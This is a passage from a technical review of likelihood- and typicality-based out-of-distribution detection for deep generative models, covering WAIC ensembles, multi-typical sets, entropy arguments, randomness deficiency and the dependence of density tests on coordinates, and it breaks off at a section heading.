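The earlier tests in this section reduce an input to a handful of numbers, but Bhumika K and colleagues use many more, taken from the nodes of a probabilistic circuit. In such a circuit, input nodes describe single variables, product nodes multiply distributions over separate groups of variables, and sum nodes mix distributions over the same group, so each node is itself a small density model. The method records the likelihoods at all selected nodes as a vector, averages these vectors over a batch, and measures the Euclidean distance between that average and the vector expected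 under the circuit.

Suppose a model gives each of two coins a 0.8 probability of landing heads, but in a batch the first coin always lands heads and the second does so 60% of the time. The average number of heads is 1.6 both under the model and in the batch, so the average log-likelihood is also the same and the entropy test can't detect the difference. At the nodes for the single coins, however, the average likelihoods are 0.80 and 0.56, while the model expects 0.68 for both. The Euclidean distance between the observed and expected values is 0.17.

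Whether 0.17 is large depends on the batch size M. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the node likelihoods under the circuit, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and z is the normal quantile for the chosen false alarm rate (1.645 for 5%), the threshold is approximately

√( tr(Σ)/M + (z/M) √(2 tr(Σ²)) )

In the coin example, this gives 0.055 for a batch of 100, so the test would flag the batch. For a batch of 10 it gives 0.175, which is just too high for the test to flag it. For circuits with a suitable structure, the expected likelihoods and Σ can be computed exactly from the circuit, so the test needs no held-out data. The coordinates with the largest differences then show which variables have shifted.

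Because the method uses no held-out data, its threshold is accurate only if the circuit models the data accurately. This explains the many false alarms on full-resolution MNIST, which the circuits fitted poorly. The method also assumes discrete variables, and two different distributions can have the same average likelihood at every selected node. The exact calculation is slow for large circuits, since the computation for each expected likelihood can grow with the square of the number of nodes.

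### "Typical set" in classifier methods

Some detectors built on classifiers use the term "typical set" in a different sense. *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the normal range of each channel, meaning each coordinate of the features that a classifier computes before its final layer. The range is the channel's average plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation, which TSRE adjusts for how well the channel distinguishes the classes, how active it is and how skewed its values are. The method moves any activation outside the range to the nearest limit, then computes an ordinary confidence-type score from the classifier's outputs. It uses neither entropy nor the density of the input, and an activation outside the range does not by itself count as a warning, so results for such methods are not evidence about whether typicality tests work.

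## Tests that use an ensemble of models

Tests that rely on one fitted density can fail wherever that density is wrong. One way to detect such errors is to use an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. Training pushes all the models towards similar likelihoods for images like the training data, but it does little to make their likelihoods similar for other images. If the likelihoods for an input differ greatly, at least some of the models must be wrong there.

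*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) gives a Bayesian version of the argument. The posterior is the distribution over parameter settings that remain plausible after training. Adding a familiar image to the training data would barely change the posterior, but adding an unfamiliar one would change it a lot, because settings that fit the old data equally well assign the new image very different likelihoods. The paper therefore scores an input by how much its likelihood varies across sampled settings.

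### The WAIC score

Choi and colleagues had already built a detector on this idea in 2018. It scores an input by

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

where the mean and the variance run over the models in the ensemble. A low score is suspicious. The name stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2010 to correct for the gap between a model's fit to training data and its fit to new data. Watanabe's theory calls for parameters drawn from the posterior. Choi and colleagues used five independently trained models as a substitute.

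With five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, using WAIC instead of the likelihood of a single model raised the AUROC from 0.075 to 1.000 against SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.997 against CelebA faces. With VAEs trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.423 to 0.766. On a dataset of credit card transactions, the AUROC for detecting fraud barely changed, going from 0.946 to 0.947.

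Choi and colleagues were puzzled by their own success, because WAIC should not be able to detect atypical inputs that have high density. Suppose that the data come from a standard Gaussian and that each model is a Gaussian with the right spread, but with a mean that is off by a random error of variance τ² in each coordinate. The variance of the log-density across models is then τ²‖x‖² plus a constant, so

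WAIC(x) = constant − (½ + τ²)‖x‖²

The score, like the density, is highest at the origin. Choi and colleagues saw the same steady decline away from the origin when they fitted ten Gaussians to slightly different samples.

They attributed the result on SVHN to disagreement between the models. The radii of the latent codes varied more from one Glow model to another for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. They concluded that it was premature to treat typicality as the only reason for the 2018 finding, because a score that corrects for errors in the likelihood had separated the two datasets.

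In the 2018 DeepMind paper, SVHN led CIFAR-10 by about 2,290 nats. If the models in an ensemble agreed perfectly about CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats in their log-likelihoods for SVHN would be enough to cancel that lead, because WAIC subtracts the variance and 48² is about 2,300. Spread over 3,072 pixel values, 48 nats is only 0.02 bits per dimension. WAIC can therefore depend on differences between training runs that hardly affect the models' overall fit.

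The score also depends on the unit of measurement, since it subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one. In bits per dimension, the same lead is about 1.08 and the same variance is about 0.0005, so subtracting the variance would have almost no effect.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 and could not reproduce the result. The WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or were higher. Their set-up differed from the original in optimizer and early stopping, but neither difference affected the outcome. They also objected that nobody had given a rigorous argument for why WAIC should measure goodness of fit.

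In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested WAIC with five PixelCNN++ models. With FashionMNIST as the training data and MNIST as the unfamiliar data, WAIC had an AUROC of 0.221, better than the 0.089 of plain likelihood but still far below chance. They also trained models on short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and used classes discovered later as the unfamiliar data. On this test, WAIC had an AUROC of 0.628 and likelihood 0.626. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) reports a more favourable result for WAIC, though its improvement over likelihood varied with the kind of model.

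Morningstar and colleagues tested WAIC with five Glow models per dataset. One of them, Alexander Alemi, had helped invent WAIC. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues tested it again with five flow-matching models per dataset. The table gives AUROC values from both papers.

| Training data | Out-of-distribution data | Glow, likelihood | Glow, WAIC | Flow matching, likelihood | Flow matching, WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
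| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.496 | 0.450 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.802 | 0.980 | 0.745 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.728 | 0.609 |

Both attempts stayed below chance on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the original AUROC was 1.000. The single-input typicality test, which needs only one model, scored 0.870 and 0.790 on the same pair in these two papers.

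To look for the reason, Bomatter and colleagues plotted the variance across their five CIFAR-10 models for each image and found that the variances of SVHN and CIFAR-10 images overlapped heavily. They suspect that flow-matching models give more stable likelihoods than the Glow models of 2018, so there is less disagreement across the ensemble to measure.

Stability can be only part of the explanation. If the variances had been negligible, WAIC would have ranked the images almost as likelihood does, and its AUROC would have stayed near 0.105. Instead, most of the flow-matching results moved towards 0.5, whether likelihood had done well or badly. Subtracting a random number from each image's score would have had a similar effect. The variance probably differed a lot between images but did not help distinguish the unfamiliar ones.

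*Resultant* (2024) compares WAIC with the likelihood of one model from the ensemble and finds that WAIC is guaranteed to be better only if that model's log-likelihood matches the ensemble average. Even then, the argument assumes that the variance is larger for unfamiliar images, an assumption that failed in 2026. A comparison table in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) repeats the original figure for WAIC, 1.000 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

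### Typical under every model

Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, use an ensemble differently. They run a typicality test under each model and accept a batch only if it passes all of them. For models q₁, …, q_K with entropies h₁, …, h_K, a batch of n inputs passes if

max over k of | −(1/n) Σ log q_k(xᵢ) − h_k | < ε

The set of accepted batches, called the multi-typical set, is the intersection of the models' typical sets. An input is rejected if its probability is too high or too low to be typical under any one model, even if all the models assign it similar probabilities.

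To test whether this helps, they drew data from a known density, an equally weighted mixture of 20 Gaussians in 100 dimensions. The clusters were so far apart that the space between them was practically empty. The models they fitted were also mixtures of 20 Gaussians, so they could match the true density exactly. They trained five models by maximum likelihood, which only weakly penalizes density placed away from the data, and drew the starting parameters at random by the same procedure as the true ones.

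Training converged, but each model used only about 12 of its 20 components. Some components had to cover more than one true cluster and put probability in the gaps between them. In the table, "truly typical" means inside the typical set of the true distribution. Each test used a single input (n = 1), with thresholds set so that about 95% of a distribution's samples fall in its own typical set.

| Model | True samples that its test accepts | Other models' samples that its test accepts | Its own samples that are truly typical |
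|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3% | 34.3–41.2% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 68.9–80.6% | 34.4% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 33.9–47.4% | 42.9% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 44.5–50.4% | 35.0% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 38.2–48.9% | 40.7% |

Each model accepted nearly all of the real data, so a check on held-out data would not have revealed a problem. But only 34% to 43% of each model's samples were truly typical, and a typicality test under any one of these models would accept most of the rest.

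Laine and Tomlin then drew 1,000 samples from each model and kept those that were typical under all five. Of the 5,000 samples, 39.9% passed, and 94.8% of those were truly typical. By these figures, the joint test rejected about 97% of the samples that weren't truly typical and only about 1% of those that were. It also accepted 96.6% of samples from the true distribution.

The last figure cannot be right if the thresholds were the same as before. An input that passes all five tests also passes the strictest one, which accepted 93.2%, so the joint test cannot accept more than that. Looser thresholds in the joint test would explain the discrepancy. A small change of threshold probably would not undo the removal of the stray samples, because that effect is large.

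A more serious limitation is that all the stray samples came from the models themselves, so the experiment covers only mistakes that a model makes often enough to appear in its samples. It includes nothing comparable to house numbers, which CIFAR-10 models never generate. Laine and Tomlin tested no images and left other kinds of data to future work.

### The theorems and their conditions

The paper also proves three theorems. One of them concerns a single typicality test that uses the exact density p. It bounds the probability that the test misses a batch of n draws from another distribution q:

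miss rate < exp(−n(C − h_p − 3ε)) + 3ε

Here C is the cross-entropy, the average surprise under p of a draw from q. The bound becomes useful as n grows if draws from q are clearly less probable under p than p's own samples. If they are more probable, as images of house numbers are, C is below h_p and the bound is greater than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the case that led researchers to typicality tests.

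The other two theorems concern the ensemble. According to the first, if every model is close enough to the true distribution, the typical sets of all the models and of the true distribution have some region in common. According to the second, if two models differ enough, their typical sets overlap in only a small fraction of the volume.

These requirements are compatible because closeness is measured between each model and the true distribution, while difference is measured between models. If each model puts half of its probability on the true distribution and half on a stray region of its own, the divergence KL(p‖q_k) is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because each model still covers all the real data. The divergence between two models is very large because neither covers the other's stray region. Intersecting their typical sets removes the stray regions and keeps what the models share.

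Laine and Tomlin infer from the two theorems that the multi-typical set must lie almost entirely inside the true typical set. This does not follow, because a small overlap between models can still lie partly or mostly outside that set. If every model in the example also put some probability on the same region outside the true typical set, the models would still differ greatly, and the intersection would include that region.

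The conditions are also very hard to meet. The proofs need n to be large, so that a typical set contains nearly all of its distribution's probability. But the theorem about the common region also requires

n < (1/4ε) ln[ (1 − 2ε) / ((K − 1)/K + ε) ]

With five models, the right side is positive only if ε is below 1/15. With ε = 0.01, it is 4.8, so n can be at most 4. But a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions would need a far larger n. Its log-density has a standard deviation of about 7.1 nats, so it would take roughly three million draws for the average surprise to fall within 0.01 nats of the entropy 99% of the time. A smaller ε widens the gap, since the permitted n grows in proportion to 1/ε and the necessary n at least in proportion to 1/ε². Only a distribution with nearly constant density could satisfy both requirements.

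The limit on how far each model may be from the true distribution is also strict. With five models, ε = 0.01 and n = 1, it is about 2.7 nats, or roughly 0.001 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image. Real flows are much further from the true distribution than this. Rescaling the latent codes of a Glow like Choi's could by itself bring the model about 58 nats closer to it.

Laine and Tomlin say that the theorems are meant to motivate the method, not to guide the choice of ε and n, and that suitable ensembles are much easier to find in practice than the bounds suggest. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the Gaussian mixture experiment.

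### False alarms and shared errors

Each added model is another chance to reject an ordinary input. If each test has a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate for five tests is between 5%, if they all reject the same ordinary inputs, and 25%, if no two reject the same one. If the tests are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 independent tests, it is about 64%.

Calibrating the largest deviation across the models on held-out images can control the total share of ordinary inputs that the tests reject. Bomatter and colleagues do this for the two statistics of Signal in the Noise, and their proof covers any number of statistics. However, each test becomes more lenient. To keep the total at 5%, five independent tests would each have to reject only about 1% of ordinary inputs, so some unfamiliar inputs that a single 5% test would catch could now pass.

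For images, it would also be sensible to replace the entropies h_k with averages over real data, as Nalisnick and colleagues did. When they used generated images instead, their typicality test with a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST flagged no NotMNIST batches, even with 25 images per batch.

Calibration does not help against an error that all the models share. In the mixture experiment, model 2 accepted 80.6% of model 3's samples, but only 42.9% of model 3's samples were truly typical. Model 2 therefore wrongly accepted at least 37.7% of them. The joint test removed most of these atypical samples because at least one other model rejected them. Model 1, for instance, accepted only 41.2% of model 3's samples.

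In that experiment the errors came from bad starting points, which differed from model to model. Image models in an ensemble usually share the same architecture, training data and objective, so different starting weights may not make their errors very different. The 2018 finding still held after averaging over five separately trained Glows. A joint typicality test might still catch the SVHN images if their likelihoods are unusually high under every model. It would miss images whose likelihoods look ordinary under every model. CIFAR-10 photographs look ordinary to this kind of test under Glow models trained on faces, and an ensemble would miss them too if that happens in every training run.

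Ensembles also multiply the computing time. Bomatter and colleagues needed about 20 hours on a graphics processor to train one flow-matching model, and adding four more for the WAIC comparison took about 400 hours in total, including the likelihood calculations. Laine and Tomlin suggest combining the ensemble's densities into one, using at each point the density under which that point is least typical, and training a single model to match it, although the combined density has only approximately the same typical set.

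### Between the two explanations

The multi-typical test draws on both sides of the dispute about why typicality tests help. Laine and Tomlin use typicality because they agree with Nalisnick and colleagues that, in high dimensions, we should expect some unfamiliar data to have high likelihood even under a good model. But they designed the ensemble to deal with misestimation. If every model were perfect, all the typical sets would be identical and one model would be enough. In their experiment, typicality under a single fitted model failed because the density was wrong, and comparing several wrong densities fixed most of the problem.

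WAIC once seemed to offer more direct evidence of misestimation. If correcting for disagreement between models had reliably separated SVHN from CIFAR-10, it would have suggested that SVHN's high likelihood was an estimation error that varied between training runs. The failed replications remove that support, but they do not favour the typical set hypothesis, because the correction would also fail if all the models made the same error.

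## The case that a perfect model would still need a typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues made the argument for typicality about fitted models, and later authors, as Zhang and colleagues observe, carried it over to the true density of the data. The argument runs as follows, with p for the density:

1. In high dimensions, a region where p is high can contain almost none of the probability.
2. Nearly all samples have a log-density within a narrow band around the average.
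3. Some inputs that a detector should flag, such as house numbers, have a log-density above that band.
4. Bishop's rule would therefore accept these inputs even if p were exactly right.
5. A test that flags log-densities on either side of the band would catch them.

Nobody disputes the first premise, which the Gaussian shell illustrates. Researchers can check the third directly only if p is the density of a fitted model. They can then compute the likelihoods, and the 2018 measurements support the premise on average. But in that case the argument shows only that a typicality test suits that model, which people who blame misestimation can accept too. If p is the true density of the data, support for the premise has to come from theory, because nobody knows that density.

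### When each test is the best one

Suppose we knew p and q, the densities of the in-distribution and the out-distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no test with the same false alarm rate catches more OOD inputs than the one that flags x when q(x)/p(x) exceeds a threshold. A designer who does not know q cannot run this test, but the lemma shows what each simpler test assumes about q.

If q is uniform over the whole region where inputs can fall, the ratio is a constant divided by p(x). Flagging a high ratio is then the same as flagging a low density, so Bishop's rule is optimal. Bishop justified his rule this way, and *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that under the same assumption it also has the highest possible AUROC.

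Other choices of q lead to other tests. In one convenient family, q is proportional to pᵃ, so q/p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹. If a is below 1, q is flatter than p, and if a is above 1, q is sharper, with more weight near the peaks.

| Out-distribution | Ratio q/p as p rises | Best test |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Falls | Flag low density |
| Flattened version of p (0 < a < 1) | Falls | Flag low density |
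| Sharpened version of p (a > 1) | Rises | Flag high density |
| Mixture of a flattened and a sharpened version | Falls, then rises | Flag both |

So a two-sided test suits a designer who does not know whether the unfamiliar data will be more spread out or more concentrated than the training data. Even then, the best cut-offs need not be equally far from the average, whereas those in the single-input typicality test are.

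Zhang and colleagues apply the same lemma to a deliberately wrong model whose density is proportional to p/q, which can be built if p/q has a finite integral. Bishop's rule applied to this model ranks inputs by the ideal ratio, so it detects samples from Q at least as well as it would with the exact density, and usually better. They count this against the view that house numbers lie where the true density is positive. This is a weak objection, though, because a perfect model of P contains no information about Q, so there is no reason why its density alone should give the best detector.

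### A narrower Gaussian

The Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.9 per coordinate, tested against a true standard Gaussian, is a sharpened version of p, with a = 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23. If s is the smaller standard deviation and d = 3,072, the log-ratio is

log q(x)/p(x) = −d log s − ½(1/s² − 1)‖x‖²

It falls as ‖x‖ grows, so it rises with p(x). The best test here flags only high densities, which is the opposite of Bishop's rule of flagging low ones.

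The average of ‖x‖² is d for samples from P and s²d for samples from Q. The average log-density under p is therefore higher for Q by

(d/2)(1 − s²) = 1,536 × 0.19 ≈ 292 nats

The log-density has a standard deviation of 39.2 nats across samples from P and 31.7 nats across samples from Q. The difference in log-density between a sample from P and a sample from Q therefore has a standard deviation of 50.4 nats, and the shift in mean log-density is 5.8 times that. Bishop's rule would order only about three pairs in a billion correctly. A two-sided test would misorder fewer than one pair in ten million, so it is almost as accurate as the best test.

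High dimension causes the failure, because the shift grows in proportion to d but the spread grows only in proportion to √d. The AUROC of Bishop's rule would be 0.47 with one coordinate, barely worse than chance, and about 0.15 with 100 coordinates.

None of this proves that house numbers relate to photographs the way the narrow Gaussian relates to the wide one. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who fitted a multivariate Gaussian to images instead of a deep model. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, one-sided likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 and two-sided likelihood had 0.76. With CelebA as the training data, the figures were 0.03 and 0.80.

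Wang and colleagues conclude that the failures may come from the geometry of high-dimensional probability rather than from a defect of deep generative models. Their result shows that the failure can occur without a neural network. But a single Gaussian describes photographs very poorly, so the result is also a case of a wrong density giving wrong rankings, which fits the misestimation account equally well.

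### The role of entropy

A more general version of the argument needs no Gaussians. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the identity behind the entropy test's blind spot. If p_θ is the density of a model P_θ, then

−E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = H[Q] + KL(Q‖P_θ)

Writing the same identity for the training distribution and subtracting gives the average lead of the unfamiliar data in log-likelihood:

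E_Q[log p_θ] − E_P[log p_θ] = H[P] − H[Q] + KL(P‖P_θ) − KL(Q‖P_θ)

For a perfect model, KL(P‖P_θ) is zero. Unfamiliar data then have a higher average log-likelihood than the training data whenever their entropy is lower by more than their divergence from the training data. In the Gaussian example, their entropy is 324 nats lower and the divergence is 32 nats, so their average log-likelihood is 292 nats higher.

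This would explain why the 2018 failure occurs in only one direction. CIFAR-10 photographs are more varied and complex than house numbers, so they presumably have higher entropy. A model trained on the photographs can therefore give house numbers a high likelihood, but when the model is trained on house numbers, both the entropy and the divergence lower the likelihood of the photographs.

OOD images can have a higher average log-likelihood than familiar images even if most individual OOD images do not. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that a random OOD input has a higher likelihood than a random familiar one. If the OOD average is higher by μ > 0, and σ² is the sum of the variances of the two sets of log-likelihoods, this probability is at least 1 − σ²/μ². For the two Gaussians, the bound is 97%, although the higher OOD likelihood is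 practically certain. The bound may be uninformative for data whose likelihoods vary widely.

We cannot tell from the identity which term is responsible in a real case. The measured lead in likelihood of house numbers under the 2018 Glow fixes only the total of the entropy difference and the two divergences. Entropy is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure it. They also concede that if the two kinds of image never overlap, the divergence from a perfect model is infinite, and so model fit "may indeed be part of the issue". The identity also holds only if images have a density over all pixel values, which they think unlikely.

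Kim and Yoon tried to show the influence of entropy by changing it. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, and added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.001 to 0.02, the AUROC of plain likelihood climbed from its usual low value to almost 1, and most of the rise came before 0.01. They also proved a lower bound on the lead of the familiar data over the noisy SVHN images, where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise:

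(d/2) log(e^(2H[Q]/d) + 2πeσ²) − H[P] − KL(P‖P_θ)

The bound rises with σ because the noise adds entropy, but it leaves out the divergence of the noisy images from the model. That divergence probably also rises, since the training images had no such noise. The experiment therefore changes two terms at once and cannot show how much of the effect is due to entropy.

At test time nobody knows which images to make noisy, so the detector uses a separate pretrained network to measure how similar each image is to the training images, and adds more noise to the less similar ones. It worked about as well when the flow received the noise without the image. In that variant, the separate network must be doing most of the detecting, and the flow mainly measures how much noise there is.

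Even if entropy is the right explanation, a typicality test is not the only possible remedy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that the test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data, H[Q], which is why it misses some out-of-distribution data. They prefer likelihood ratios, which subtract the log-likelihood under a reference model R, such as an image compressor, from the log-likelihood under the trained model. On average, this cancels H[Q] and leaves the difference between two divergences, KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P_θ).

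### Whether one image has a typical set

The equipartition property justifies assuming that the average log-density of a large batch falls in a narrow band. A single photograph is only one draw, so the same assumption holds for it only if log-density varies little from one photograph to the next.

Nalisnick and colleagues address this in a footnote, where they treat the coordinates of a single input as the sequence of draws, as in the Gaussian example. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, but equipartition also holds for some dependent sequences, those from stationary ergodic processes. Roughly, such a process has the same statistics everywhere, and any one long sample is enough to estimate them. Photographs do not obviously qualify, since a picture of clear sky, however large, does not show what a forest looks like. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, also doubts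 that the statistics of each realistic image represent the entire distribution.

Mathematicians have also proved concentration for log-concave densities, which are those, like the Gaussian, whose logarithm is concave. *Concentration of the information in data with log-concave distributions* (2010) shows that the variance of the log-density is then at most a constant times the dimension n, and notes that there is no reason to expect this in general. *Optimal Concentration of Information Content For Log-Concave Densities* (2015) gives the sharp bound, which is n. In 3,072 dimensions, that allows a standard deviation of 55 nats, or 0.026 bits per dimension. But a log-concave density cannot have several separate peaks, so the result does not cover distinct clusters. Wang and colleagues, who themselves argue from typicality, say they know of no concentration results beyond these two families.

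Measurements on photographs suggest that their log-densities vary widely rather than concentrating around one value. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to output log-densities directly and applied it to 50,000 greyscale ImageNet test images at 64 × 64 pixels. The densities of the most and least probable images differed by a factor of about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 32,000 nats. The log-densities of 50,000 draws from a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian would span less than 400 nats.

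Images of such low density appear in a finite dataset because they occupy a very large volume, as in the Gaussian shell. Heavily textured images have low densities, but they vastly outnumber images of a small object on a blank background, which have the highest densities. In photographs, though, volume and density seem to balance over an enormous range of densities, not just in one thin shell.

These figures come from a fitted model, so they could be wrong. As a partial check, Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data. With 100,000 training images each, the networks assigned nearly identical log-densities to every image. This agreement rules out large random errors but not errors that both networks share.

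If the range is roughly right, the second premise fails for single photographs. The ImageNet range is about 11 bits per dimension, while SVHN's average lead over CIFAR-10 was 1.08. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but a lead of that size could easily fall within the normal variation between photographs. The argument is stronger for batches, because averaging over independent photographs narrows the band, however wide it starts.

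Without concentration, a typicality test can fail even when the density is exact. Suppose half the training data comes from the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and half from the Gaussian with standard deviation 0.9. The samples form two shells, at radii of about 55.4 and 49.9, and the average surprise is 324 nats higher on the outer shell. The test treats the entropy as the ideal surprise, but the entropy lies midway between the two averages, so nearly every genuine sample is more than 100 nats from it, and usually about 160. A point at a radius of about 52.4 has a surprise almost equal to the entropy, although fewer than one sample in ten thousand lies that far from its own shell. The test would therefore rate this point as more typical than almost all the real data, a mistake that density of states estimation would avoid.

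### Whether the typical set is the right set

Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even where concentration holds. Many sets other than the typical set are also small and contain nearly all the probability, yet these two properties are the usual reason for flagging everything outside the typical set.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, all heads is the most probable sequence but not a typical one. Replacing one sequence in the typical set, say 750 heads followed by 250 tails, with all heads gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability, because all heads is more probable than the sequence it replaced. By the usual reasoning, a detector should then accept all heads and flag the other sequence. The typical set differs from such alternatives in that its members are nearly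 equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why that property should matter for detection.

The best reply is that all heads has a simple alternative explanation. The coin may have two heads, or the program that simulates it may have a bug. Theis develops this idea with a quantity from algorithmic information theory, the randomness deficiency:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

Here K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode x with an efficient code designed for P. If a much shorter description of x exists, x has a pattern that P does not account for.

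A sequence of 1,000 heads has a surprise of 415 bits under the biased coin. A program that prints it might take 30 bits, so its deficiency is about 385 bits. An irregular sequence with 750 heads has a surprise of 811 bits and no description much shorter than that, so its deficiency is close to zero. The sequence that Zhang and colleagues removed, 750 heads followed by 250 tails, also has a short description, and its deficiency is around 760 bits, higher than that of all heads. A good detector should flag both this sequence and all heads.

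This cut-off limits how often the test rejects genuine samples. If no program is the beginning of another, the sum of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ over all x is at most 1. The average of 2ᵁ over samples from P is therefore also at most 1, so a genuine sample has a deficiency of k bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. This holds for any P, even if its log-densities don't concentrate.

The deficiency is also a Neyman–Pearson test. Up to a constant, K(x) is the surprise of x under a mixture S of all the distributions that a computer program can generate, with more weight on simpler ones. The weights are essential. Theis notes that a test for each particular sequence, all counted equally, would reject every possible outcome, since any given sequence is extremely improbable. If the mixture gives a distribution Q the weight π_Q, then

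U(x) ≥ log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)) − log₂ (1/π_Q)

so for any computable Q, the score never falls below that of the test designed for Q by more than a fixed penalty, and the penalty is small if Q is simple.

The reply supports the verdict on all heads but not the typicality test. For a fair coin, every sequence of N tosses has a surprise of exactly N bits, so the typical set contains all of them, including all heads. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) makes the same point about the alternating sequence 101010…, which it calls "atypical in all but the weakest sense". The typicality test agrees with the deficiency only when the pattern changes the likelihood.

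Nobody can compute K(x) in general, so Theis treats the length of a compressed image file as a practical substitute, which turns the deficiency into the compression correction. That correction works well with some models and badly with others.

### Changing the coordinates

The most sweeping argument that a perfect density is not enough comes from Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. An image file is only one way of recording a scene, and an invertible change of format loses no information. They propose as a principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, such a change should not affect which inputs count as anomalies. Density-based tests violate this principle. If z = f(x), then

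p(z) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

and the determinant can differ from point to point. Take a variable x whose density is e⁻ˣ for positive x. The density at 0.1 is 0.90 and at 5 it is 0.007, so Bishop's rule finds 5 more suspicious. If one records z = e⁻²ˣ instead, the density becomes ½eˣ. It is now 0.55 for the first value and 74 for the second, and the ranking has reversed.

A change of coordinates can also defeat the typicality test. If x has density e⁻ˣ on x > 0, recording z = e⁻ˣ instead makes the density 1 everywhere on (0, 1), so every input's negative log-density equals the entropy and the test can never flag anything. Le Lan and Dinh show that some change of coordinates does this to any distribution whose density is positive throughout a convex region. They also prove that one can give each point x any density s(x), provided s is continuous and stays above some positive number. The construction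 keeps every coordinate but the last, which it stretches by p(x)/s(x), where p is the original density.

The Gaussian example depends on coordinates in the same way. If we describe each point by its distance r from the origin and a set of angles, the density gains a factor of r³⁰⁷¹ for the amount of space at that distance. The narrower Gaussian's samples, whose average log-density was 292 nats higher than that of the genuine samples, now average 32 nats lower. Bishop's rule would then work to some extent, with an AUROC of about 0.72, so the failure that motivated typicality depends partly on the use of pixel coordinates.

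Fixing the distribution of the new coordinates does not help. For any two points, Le Lan and Dinh construct an invertible map that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. A flow could therefore turn its training data into an exact standard Gaussian and still send a chosen ordinary image to the centre, where almost no samples fall. This is a more serious problem for tests on latent codes than rotation, which preserves each code's distance from the centre.

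They also give an example in which the exact density doesn't match what a person would find odd. Nearly all pixels in a picture are close to black, with values spread over a cube of side 10 in colour space. About one in a thousand is white, with values in a cube of side 1. The black region has a thousand times the volume and a thousand times the probability, so the two densities are equal. One pixel in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, with a density about ten times lower. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd, but both Bishop's rule and the typicality test would flag only the grey ones.

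Cameras, contrast adjustment and resizing all change the coordinates, and nobody chooses them with anomaly detection in mind, so the problem is not limited to contrived maps that swap two chosen points. The ratio q/p does not change with the coordinates, because the determinant appears in both densities and cancels. The meaning of "uniform" does depend on the coordinates. Bishop's rule is the best test against outliers that are uniform in the chosen format, so a different format implies a different guess about the outliers. Le Lan and Dinh therefore recommend stating that guess openly, as a background distribution in a density ratio.

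Le Lan and Dinh's result supports the claim that a perfect density can fail under Bishop's rule, but gives no reason to prefer a typicality test. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the result is also limited by its assumption that the density is positive everywhere. A change of coordinates divides the density by a determinant, which leaves a density of zero at zero, so it cannot move an impossible input into the support or rank it above a possible one. The re-ranking therefore matters for house numbers only if the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs could produce them.

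## The case that the model's density is wrong

Zhang and colleagues assume that CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers have disjoint supports, meaning that no image could come from both distributions. They assume the same about images of clothing and handwritten digits. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give every SVHN image a density of zero and every CIFAR-10 photograph a positive density. Bishop's rule would separate the two datasets with an AUROC of 1, making a typicality test unnecessary. Real models give house numbers a high density, so on this view the models must be wrong.

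The way people assembled CIFAR-10 makes the assumption reasonable. According to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the dataset's makers searched the internet for each class name, and human labelers then removed the images that did not match. This process should exclude images of house numbers.

Models trained on CIFAR-10 never seem to generate house numbers, which is puzzling. Zhang and colleagues reply that a model can be badly wrong about the density in a region so small that the region's total probability stays negligible.

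### A million items and ten thousand

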